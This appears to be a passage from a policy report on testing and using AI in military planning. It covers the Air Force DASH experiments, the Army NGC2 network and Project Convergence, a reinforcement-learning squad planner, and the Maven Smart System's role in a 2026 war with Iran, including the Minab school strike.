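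Wolfe proposes giving the model a profile of the Russian leader that covers his tolerance for risk and the events that might provoke him. Earlier evidence on such profiles is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues found that extreme personality descriptions made no significant difference. Payne described one of the leaders in his study as unpredictable and fond of bravado, and models playing that leader referred to their unpredictable reputation. But each model's general tendencies persisted whichever leader it played, so the profile may have influenced its explanations more than its choices.

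A model must also follow the rules of the game. On 28 November 2025, wargamers at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger ran an experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), AI that played a complete game by itself told a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". When AI worked with people, it explained the rules well but was less accurate at applying them. It improved significantly after the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format. The centre names no model and gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The errors matter for training because Blue may prepare for enemy moves that the rules or physics would not allow.

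As far as the published descriptions show, no player in these games played the same opponent again with a record of the previous game. Players who did would probably learn a model's habits quickly. The attachés, for example, could rely on Red to escalate one step at a time and never to threaten nuclear war. They might then beat it regularly without getting any better at facing Russia, just as the program that beat KataGo remained a novice at ordinary Go. Organisers could measure how well a model adapts by giving it the records of earlier games, letting Blue repeat whatever worked, and counting the games until Red stops it from working.

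## American trials of AI planning tools and command networks

In 2025 and 2026, the U.S. Air Force and Army tested AI planning tools and a new command network with serving troops. The Air Force timed software against human planners in Las Vegas. The Army brought roughly 10,000 people to the Mojave Desert, where a division using the new network fought a regiment whose regular job is to play the enemy. Both services reported faster work, but neither gave a figure for how well its system performs against an opponent who has learned how it works.

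### The Air Force's planning sprints

In the Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, software teams build small programs to help with one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight.

DASH-1 took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to a photo caption in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported the Air Force's claim that AI had sped up planning sevenfold without adding mistakes. The ratio means little without the underlying times and error rates, since a sevenfold gain on an easy task may disappear on a hard one.

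In DASH-2, held that summer, crews had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this by hand and had two weeks to write software to help. Crews working alone then competed with crews using the software. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article from the Air Force's own public affairs staff, reports that the software gave recommendations in under ten seconds and that its accuracy was "on par" with the crews'.

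Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, was more cautious. He told reporters that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might pick an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Both accounts can be true, because crews working by hand also make mistakes, but neither includes the crews' error rate. Breaking Defense points out that people find subtle errors like this harder to catch than absurd ones.

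The software's speed gain was 120-fold measured by how soon options arrived and 400-fold measured by options per minute. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley reports that in one case 70% of a program's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 out of 300 would be faulty, and an officer who spent a minute on each of the 300 would need five hours to find them. Many of the valid ones may be near-copies of each other, which in Ashby's terms add no variety.

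Henley adds that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%. It is encouraging that the developers traced the fault within days, but they were working on known problems and had judges to tell them which answers were wrong. In a war, a staff may have to lose some weapons to learn which answers are wrong.

### What 97% viable means

DASH-3, in September 2025, moved from single weapons to whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems ranging from a routine airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The operators and the software started from the same 20 or so pages of briefing papers, including the commander's aims and tables showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target.

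In the Air Force's DASH experiment, operators took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were judged viable and tactically valid. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software took less than a minute and that the best tool scored 97%. The article does not define "viable" or name the judges. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* doesn't either, and reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, said the tools considered risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the routes. A viable plan was therefore probably one that the force could carry out and that followed sound tactics, though an enemy could still anticipate it. Neither article describes an opponent who reacted to the plans, so the results don't show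 how many of the best tool's viable plans would have worked against one.

Seven teams took part, but Ohlund gave a score only for the "best in class" tool, which he compared with the typical human result instead of the best human crew's. Because the winner was chosen after the event, its score also tends to overstate its true performance. If all seven tools were equally good, each plan had an 80% chance of being viable, and judges scored 20 plans from each tool, the highest of the seven scores would average about 91%. Luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, but a force that bought the winning tool should expect somewhat less than 97%.

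Ohlund gave reasons to be careful with the human score. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The Air Force also used unclassified imitations of its data, which the operators did not know, so that companies could take part without security clearance for real networks. Under time pressure the operators forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas the best tools kept all of it. This is an advantage in any crisis that presents a staff with unfamiliar material, but the trial probably overstates the gap for planners doing their usual work.

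The winning company had also prepared the briefing papers for its tool by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written parts. The published planning time of one minute does not include this work. In a war, the tables would change whenever the enemy found a way to defeat a missile, and somebody would have to prepare them again before the tool could plan properly. This work would be part of the correction time.

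DASH-3 could not show whether the tools still made the kind of mistake Claude described. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people announced airfield closures and delays themselves. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the results 80% solutions that gave her a good starting point.

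None of the tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund. Generating courses of action is only one of the Air Force's 13 steps for producing an executable plan. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and its errors were independent, about a third of the plans would contain at least one error. People would catch some of these errors if the faster pace left them time to check.

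### A command network for the Army

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, covers far more of the command pipeline than DASH did. It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data, and it provides applications that run on the data to everyone from soldiers to corps headquarters. Anduril built the first prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies for about $100 million, and had a version working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

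BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, describes an Army memo of 5 September 2025 about a prototype of the system. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. The prototype also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that needed checking. Chiulli thought an enemy would probably be able to get into the system and stay there unnoticed.

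Such access would help an enemy adapt. An opponent who could see the commander's map would no longer have to guess whether its launchers were well hidden, and the counter time would shrink. Without logs, the force would also take longer to find out why its strikes kept missing.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but this did not address Chiulli's criticism of how the whole system controlled access. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped to sort and reduce the risks. Such reviews are meant partly to find flaws in prototypes early. Anduril was promoting the system's speed that same month, though speed does not show that a network is secure. Its website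 contrasted howitzer crews in Colorado who fired "digitally in seconds" with crews on the old system who struggled with delays.

The Army has since described stricter procedures. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials say that every application goes through code scans and risk assessments before use, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defences over the past year. During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether an intruder had taken it over. Such automation should help the Army notice attacks sooner, although an enemy might learn to trigger it and make the Army cut off its own software. The officials did not give a new risk rating.

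### Jammers and red teams

The 4th Infantry Division tested the network in a series of exercises in Colorado. In Ivy Sting 4, early in 2026, a simulated jammer cut a cavalry squadron's connection to the division's cloud. Defense One reports that the squadron could still follow the battle and carry out its tasks, as mission command requires. It had to find the jammer without satellite images and destroy it with mortars, after which its data and the division's merged again. But the jammer was simulated, and the account does not mention anyone changing its frequency or moving it to save it from being destroyed.

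Ivy Mass, in May, was the first test of the full division and the first with both electronic and cyber-attacks. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the division faced 11 cyber red-team units, which looked for gaps in the network and spoofed WiFi passwords, a dozen high-powered jammers, and equipment that imitated attacks on GPS. The Army also placed devices inside the division's own formations to disrupt its links. According to the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*, soldiers then had to work out whether a failure came from a broken cable, faulty hardware or an enemy, and move to a backup. Finding the cause is the first part of correction time.

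Emulating a jammer inside the network also avoids American legal restrictions on jamming, which date from 1934. An officer in a Michigan National Guard account says these restrictions make realistic training difficult.

Ivy Mass had a weaker enemy on the ground, since a battalion of the same division played it. Major Emerson Davis, one of the division's operations officers, says in the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* that working beside the companies' engineers had helped fix problems faster. That improvement should be measured. Putting engineers next to users removes several layers of approval, as it did in Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers, but a company may not be able to send engineers to every brigade in a war.

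On 22 June the Army chose a single common data layer for the network, with Anduril leading the work and Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners. The decision is part of a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) cites ten months of exercises to justify the choice. It states that the division fought through the attacks at Ivy Mass but does not report how many attacks succeeded.

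Divisions will share the data layer but can have different applications, computing equipment and radio links. If March's simulation is any guide, this mixture is sensible, because the common layer lets a fix spread quickly while the differences preserve some variety. But an enemy who found a flaw in the data layer could use it against every division.

### Project Convergence Capstone 6

The Army chose the data layer a month before its hardest test of the network, Capstone 6 of Project Convergence, its main series of technology experiments. Capstone 6 ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026) puts the number of soldiers at 9,700, compared with about 4,000 in a normal training period there. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment played the enemy,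 as it does every month for visiting brigades. Live troops fired blanks. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, published by DVIDS, the American military's media service, reports that computer simulations added neighbouring divisions, more enemy forces and heavy message traffic.

The regiment was a professional opponent, but it is unclear whether it had free play. The Army called it "relentless" but did not report whether it could change its plans to exploit the network or whether it ever beat the division. Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who directed the experiment, told reporters that "we began to turn the dials up" as the division moved across the desert, so the organisers controlled at least some of the pressure. After Millennium Challenge, an analyst would want a list of anything they had forbidden the regiment to do.

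Capstone 6 also left gaps in its testing of electronic attack. Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the simulations, hoped to model effects such as jamming and cyber-attack more fully by the next experiment. At sea, a team tested Hammer of the Gods, an emitter that disrupts satellite navigation, but EIN Presswire's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 experiments with Hammer of the Gods* does not mention anyone aiming it at the division's network.

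Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the division, said the shared map worked best. He told reporters that seeing friendly soldiers and suspected enemy positions had helped the division fire and manoeuvre faster (Axios, *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of poor connections. Others were still learning to use their tablets and kept maps on whiteboards, which also gave them a backup that no enemy could hack.

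Later reports were less favourable. Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, a Polish article that relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes drone batteries that ran down early and drones that lost contact behind hills. Electromagnetic interference and competition for frequencies contributed to these problems, and soldiers had to keep controlling flights they might have expected to be autonomous. It is unclear how much of the interference came from the opposing force and how much from thousands of friendly devices.

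In the best-documented correction, soldiers cooled Starlink satellite terminals that had overheated at more than 100 degrees Fahrenheit and were passing less data. There were no contractors in the field, so the soldiers soaked T-shirts in ice water and laid them on the antennas, as Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports. They did this without asking anyone's permission. An enemy would have made the correction harder by looking for another weakness once the antennas were cool.

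The U.S. Army declared the network "ready to scale" on 29 July, the last day of the experiment (*Army leaders*, 2026). The Army can hardly have finished analysing the data from its more than 100 assessors by then. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" and planned to spend the next year refining how his division fights with it. Deliveries were due to begin later in 2026 with the headquarters of I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific. The Army has asked for nearly $4 billion for 2027. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) gives a figure of $904 million for research and development, presumably part of that sum.

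Army Secretary Dan Driscoll justified the programme by arguing that the side that moves fastest from sensing a target to striking it wins. The experiment also focused on speed. An officer in DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* said the organisers set out to evaluate how quickly data moves across the network and how this helps commanders to coordinate. In its announcement, the Army reports that the network shortens the kill chain, but not by how much, or whether the gain lasted through the nine days as the regiment got used to the division's methods.

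### Planning an attack for ten soldiers

The Army also wants the network to help small units plan. At Capstone 6, its research laboratory tried COA-GPT, a generative AI tool that the laboratory says could cut planning from hours or days to seconds. The announcement, the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), contains no results. Corbett's *AGAMOTTO* (2026) gives mostly disappointing results for a tool that works differently.

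Corbett works at West Point's Army Cyber Institute. His prototype copies a squad leader's plan from a military map application into a simulator. It can play the plan through, which worked for one squad following a set route. It can also look for a better plan by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from points for good and bad results. Corbett gave it a simple mission for about ten soldiers, who had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village at Fort Irwin. He allowed six hours, about as long as a small unit has to plan, and used a $4,000 to $5,000 computer that a unit could take along.

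Early attempts took more than eight hours. Corbett then ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed and tried five versions of the training.

| Version | Hours | Average points | Enemies killed per run | Own losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.8 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 2.6 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 3.5 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter planning horizon | 3.5 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
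| No points for individual casualties | 3.5 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

Every version finished within six hours, but none accomplished the mission. Corbett thinks the software probably settled too early on a mediocre solution. His scoring may also have encouraged it to avoid fighting. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points and each enemy killed earned 0.45, so wiping out ten enemies without loss was worth 9.5. Each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002, and a run could last 5,000 steps. If each step counted as a decision, a squad could earn up to 10 points by approaching without ever attacking. The highest-scoring version killed nobody, and the only one that killed anyone earned 2.04 points, partly because it got no points for kills.

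A leader would spot a plan that never attacks, but might not notice a subtler mismatch between the points and the mission. The simulation was also much simpler than a real village. Soldiers could not enter buildings or take cover in them, and there were no drones, artillery or vehicles. By some estimates, drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, so a plan that ignores them could be worse than having no plan.

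The software also needs training for each combination of terrain, enemy and mission, and it trains against the enemy the leader expects. If a scout finds the real enemy somewhere else, the leader may need another training run of about three hours. Corbett proposes starting the search from the leader's own plan instead of random movement, which may save time, but he has not tested this.

### Who checks the results

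The Air Force ran DASH and evaluated the plans itself. At Capstone 6 the Army tested its own network, under a general whose command develops the Army's future concepts. Services commonly run experiments this way because they want soldiers and engineers to improve a product together. Such experiments are a weaker basis for deciding whether to buy the product. Chiulli's memo is evidence that an official inside a service can be blunt about a favoured project, but the public learned of it only because reporters obtained it.

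Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee weapons tests under realistic combat conditions, independently of the services, and report the results to Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, saying much of its work was redundant. These 46 people oversee testing across all the services, so they will have little time for software that changes every few weeks. The Army's announcement that its network was ready to scale does not mention an evaluation by the office.

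The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had criticised the wider effort a month before the cuts. Its report *Defense Command and Control* (April 2025) found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its investments in connecting the services' networks or track progress towards that goal. It also recommended a more systematic way of sharing lessons from experiments. Without one, the Army might field a planning tool that overlooks cloud even if the Air Force had already found that fault in its own tools.

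### A trial that would measure adaptation

The Army already has a professional opposing force, red teams, equipment that imitates jamming, and simulations that can join live troops to virtual ones. It could use them to measure counter time and correction time if the same opponents met repeatedly and both sides could change between meetings. The following design is this report's own proposal.

Three kinds of Blue staff would command the same forces on the same mission. An ordinary staff would use the older systems. A centralised staff would use the AI tools but need the usual approvals for every change to them. A decentralised staff would have the same tools and could change their settings, alert rules and instructions itself. Comparing the ordinary staff with the others would show what the tools add, and comparing the two AI-assisted staffs would show the effect of the approvals.

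Each staff would fight eight rounds, one a week, against the same Red team. Red would have free play, keep its notes between rounds and have a copy of any software a real enemy could buy. It would see which of its launchers Blue had hit, but not Blue's screens unless its hackers got in. After each round the organisers would restore both sides' forces, so that one early disaster did not end the trial. They would also publish a log of every time they had overruled Red.

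In rounds one, four and eight, the Blue staff would also fight a Red team that had never met it. Without these extra fights, a drop in Blue's success against its regular Red team could be due to fatigue or a harder scenario. If Blue did well against new teams but badly against its regular opponent, it would be losing because that opponent had studied it.

| Quantity | How to record it |
|---|---|
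| Success rate | Share of Red's real targets that Blue hits, taken from the simulation's own record |
| Wrong strikes | Blue's strikes on decoys, civilians and its own units |
| Counter time | From Blue's first use of a method until its success rate has halved |
| Time to notice | From then until somebody on Blue's staff records that the method is failing |
| Time to fix | From then until most units have a change that restores at least half the loss |
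| Deference | Share of deliberately faulty recommendations that officers approve |

Suppose a targeting method starts well in week one, loses half its success in week three and recovers in week six. Counter time is two weeks, and correction time, which includes both noticing the problem and fixing it, is three. The method therefore works for two weeks in every five, or 40% of the time. The last row measures automation bias, a concern of the Brennan Center, an American legal institute. Organisers would have to intercept the faulty orders before they affected the round.

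A single campaign would prove little. The organisers would need about 170 attempts for each kind of staff to tell a 55% success rate from a 40% one with reasonable confidence, if every attempt were independent. But attempts in the same round share a plan and an opponent, so they tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 attempts a round and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each kind of staff would need about 490 attempts, or 25 rounds. That would take at least four eight-week campaigns for each kind of staff, with different people each time. Most of this would have to be simulated, with occasional live exercises to check that the simulated jamming and sensors behave like real ones.

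Somebody other than the companies, the division or the programme office should run the trial and set the pass mark before it starts. A reasonable pass mark would require AI-assisted staffs to do better than ordinary staffs against the regular Red team in the last three rounds, with no more wrong strikes per hit. The tools could fail even if the staffs using them won every early round. Publishing the counter and correction times, but not the weaknesses that Red found, would let Congress judge the result without showing an enemy how to exploit the tools.

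American officers playing Red would still think like Americans in some ways. Weekly rounds would also capture changes to software and tactics but few changes to equipment. Ukraine, for example, took much longer than eight weeks to produce fibre-optic drones in quantity. The organisers could let both sides order new equipment and deliver it after a realistic delay, but they would have to guess how long an enemy's factories would take.

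## Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

Unlike in the American trials, the opponent in the war with Iran had months to learn from the system and strong reasons to do so. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American headquarters planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. The Pentagon has announced how many targets it struck but has released little about which strikes went wrong and why, so outsiders can judge Maven's speed far better than its accuracy.

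### From data feeds to a strike

Maven Smart System is the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with image recognition for drone footage. The platform combines that image recognition with many other feeds. CSIS reports that Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, had connected it to 179 data sources by 2024.

When its image-recognition models find a possible target in live satellite or drone video, Maven draws a yellow box around it. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The object then appears on a map that also includes radar data, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly units. When a user picks a target, Maven ranks the available aircraft and weapons by how soon they could strike, their distance and the fuel they need. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*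 (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March that staff used to move this information between eight or nine separate systems by hand.

Language models work on top of this map. Users can question them in plain words, and the models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. From late 2024 the model was Anthropic's Claude. Before the war, Maven and Claude together produced hundreds of possible targets with exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post sources quoted in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish article that relays BBC reporting, says the software also helped staff write one-page reports for their superiors.

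Some of Maven's work is ordinary data handling. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it was a fair question how much of Maven was AI and how much was sorting and matching records. He made the remark in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion held a little over three months into the war. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because even a perfect image model can't correct an outdated database entry.

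Shanahan explained that when software finds a target, staff must then nominate it, and a three-star commander usually decides whether to strike. This may take less than ten minutes for a target that turns up during the day. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. But RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. People are also responsible for the data, including whether a building is still used for the purpose listed in its file.

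### What the speed figures measure

The best-known measure of Maven's gains comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the American agency that analyses satellite imagery, said the 20 had done better, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it may leave out people elsewhere who label images and keep the target files current, whose work the 20 rely on.

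Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a more dramatic figure on American television, saying that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. That would cut the planning time per strike from 5.6 hours of work to about 14 seconds, if the 50 people worked eight hours every day. Sankar's company sells the product, and he did not say how much checking others do before or after those four hours.

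The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion. Both can't be right unless they define pace differently, since doubling implies that the older methods managed something under 500 targets a day. The number struck also depended on how many missiles and aircraft were ready and how long staff had spent preparing the target list, so Maven accounts for only part of the pace.

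The pace then dropped, settling at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If Maven could plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, planning no longer limited the campaign.

Human review could still have limited it. Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The table shows how much time that rate would leave for human review. Its staffing figures are invented, and nobody has published how long reviewers took in Iran.

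| Illustration | Time per recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour, one reviewer | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour, 20 reviewers, each target seen by two | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour, 20 reviewers, each target seen by one | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 in 24 hours, ten reviewers on duty, each target seen by one | 14 minutes |

If properly checking a building's current use took ten minutes, 20 people would need more than eight hours to check one hour of Maven's output. The actual workload would be smaller, because reviewers would skip targets the software had dismissed and staff had picked the first day's targets before the war began. But raising the number of recommendations without adding reviewers leaves less time for each review.

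### Snow, foliage, desert and decoys

Maven had a mixed record before the war with Iran. The United States gave Ukraine a basic version after Russia's 2022 invasion to help it identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered the system, and that it also did worse in desert, where the weather can suddenly change the landscape. Retraining can help with snow and sand, but an opponent can then introduce a new kind of decoy. Iran has large areas of desert, and its army has good reason to use decoys.

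Measuring Maven's error rate requires records of when people used it. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's technology chief said image recognition had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a military spokesperson first said there was no sign that the targeting had involved AI, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology chief had described. A force that can't tell which of its strikes used the software can't compare their error rate with that of its other strikes, and will be slow to notice if an enemy starts to fool the software.

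### How Iran adapted

Iran responded mainly by avoiding the kind of fight Maven was built for. According to Shanahan, Iran chose at the start of the war to give up the conventional fight, which it knew it would lose, and wage something closer to an economic war with thousands of cheap drones. As far as he could tell, the drones had no AI. Most flew to coordinates that crews had entered before launch.

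Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, said Iran changed its targets in the first weeks. At first it mixed drones into large barrages of ballistic and cruise missiles and hit places such as hotels in Israel and the Gulf states. It soon turned the drones on American military sites and Gulf oil and gas plants, and the damage to Qatar's natural gas facilities will probably limit its production for years. She said Iran also attacked radars, communication systems and the tanker aircraft that refuel American jets. Each tanker lost reduces the number of aircraft that can reach a target, however quickly Maven ranks the targets.

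Iran also hit an Amazon data centre. According to RUSI, Amazon's cloud service hosts Maven, but there is no reason to think Maven ran in that building. Shanahan discussed the strike as an attack on commercial property.

Iran would probably have fought this way against any stronger air force, with or without AI, so the change is weak evidence that Iranians studied Maven in particular. But it does show how an opponent can make a targeting system less important without deceiving it, because finding a command post in Iran faster doesn't protect a gas plant in Qatar.

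McAuliffe thought early reports that Russia was sending improved drones to Iran seemed credible. Iran had given Russia parts and blueprints for its Shahed drones from about 2022, and Russia improved the drones in its war with Ukraine. If the reports are right, Iran can get better guidance without repeating each round of trial and error, which would shorten the counter time C.

Missile launchers are a more direct test of Maven. Stewart and Ali of Reuters report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that the allies divided the targets early in the war, with Israel striking launch sites in the west and the United States striking launch sites and naval targets in the south. Central Command accused Iran of firing from heavily populated areas, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Launching from among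 civilians would slow a strike on the launcher, because staff must estimate the harm to bystanders while the launcher drives away.

Speed should help most here. If a mobile launcher is exposed for ten minutes, a pipeline that takes 30 will always miss it, but one that takes five may not. Ashby's law doesn't cover this case, where the response is right but late. Decoys undo the advantage. If there are three decoys for every real launcher, a force that has 100 missiles and strikes everything that looks like a launcher will fire about 75 of them at decoys, and faster software would only use up the missiles sooner.

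The 1991 Gulf War shows the risk of judging such a campaign by how often the enemy fires. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the U.S. Air Force, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any launchers rather than decoys or trucks. Iraq's launches still fell sharply after the first week or so, apparently because its crews were busy hiding.

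Iran fired its large barrages in the first weeks, and by June the two sides were in something like a ceasefire that both kept testing. In late November, Iran was still striking American forces and oil tankers. Destroyed launchers could explain the drop in fire, but so could hidden crews, missiles saved for later or a political decision to hold back. An analyst would need to compare daily launches with confirmed launcher losses, and check whether firing recovered when the bombing paused, to distinguish these explanations.

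The evidence from Iran's command structure is similarly hard to interpret. The first day's strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and by early April American forces had hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, yet Iran kept attacking. The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, had reorganised in the late 2000s around provincial commands that could fight on if they lost contact with Tehran. Iran's continued attacks fit the prediction that delegated command withstands strikes on headquarters and communications. But Khamenei's son succeeded him, so Iran still had a central leadership, and crews who send pre-programmed drones to fixed coordinates need few orders.

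### Thirteen thousand targets

The White House's total of 13,000 included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, together about 38% of the total, according to Klare. These figures count the targets American forces struck and don't measure how many were still in use, how many Iran repaired, or how much less Iran could do afterwards.

Shanahan said the strikes had "decimated" Iran's conventional forces right at the start. Other aims are further off. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively under blockade in late November, with few tankers risking the passage. O'Connor also relays an Axios report that Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon in July that the target list was "mostly exhausted".

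If the target list was exhausted, the remaining threat was probably mostly things that were hard to list, such as cheap drones and small mobile crews. Alternatively, Cooper may have meant only the targets that his political superiors would let him strike. Either way, a staff that measures progress by the share of listed targets destroyed would put itself close to 100% while the enemy kept shooting.

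Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said that targeting systems maximise the number of targets and don't address whether more strikes will win the war. His criticism is fair, but it applies mainly to the leaders, who set the priorities behind Maven's rankings.

Klare writes that Maven can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes. That feedback covers only whether a bomb destroyed what it hit. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of who made the decision.

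### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, and Iran at first claimed at least 168 dead.

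The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy base. American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows bright paint, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school operated openly and had a website.

At least one American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 and logged remarks about them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst's system was not connected to the main military database that feeds targeting, so the correction went about seven years without reaching the people who needed it. The delay was entirely on the American side, since no enemy was hiding anything.

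Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described how the old entry led to a strike. Staff loaded the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other possible targets, and Maven's recommendations for the first day included it. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven cut work on the target lists from hours to several minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why.

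Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, a check outside the software, by roughly 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site. The site had a playground, and such teams map a target's civilian surroundings, but the officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the error.

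None of this shows that an AI model mistook a school for a base. The wrong label came from a database that people maintained, and it was wrong before Maven received it. In March, officials blamed human error and told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. RUSI also considers the strike a human error, although it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in some steps. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played a part, according to Clubic. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar disputes the account that Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and says he is waiting for the final report.

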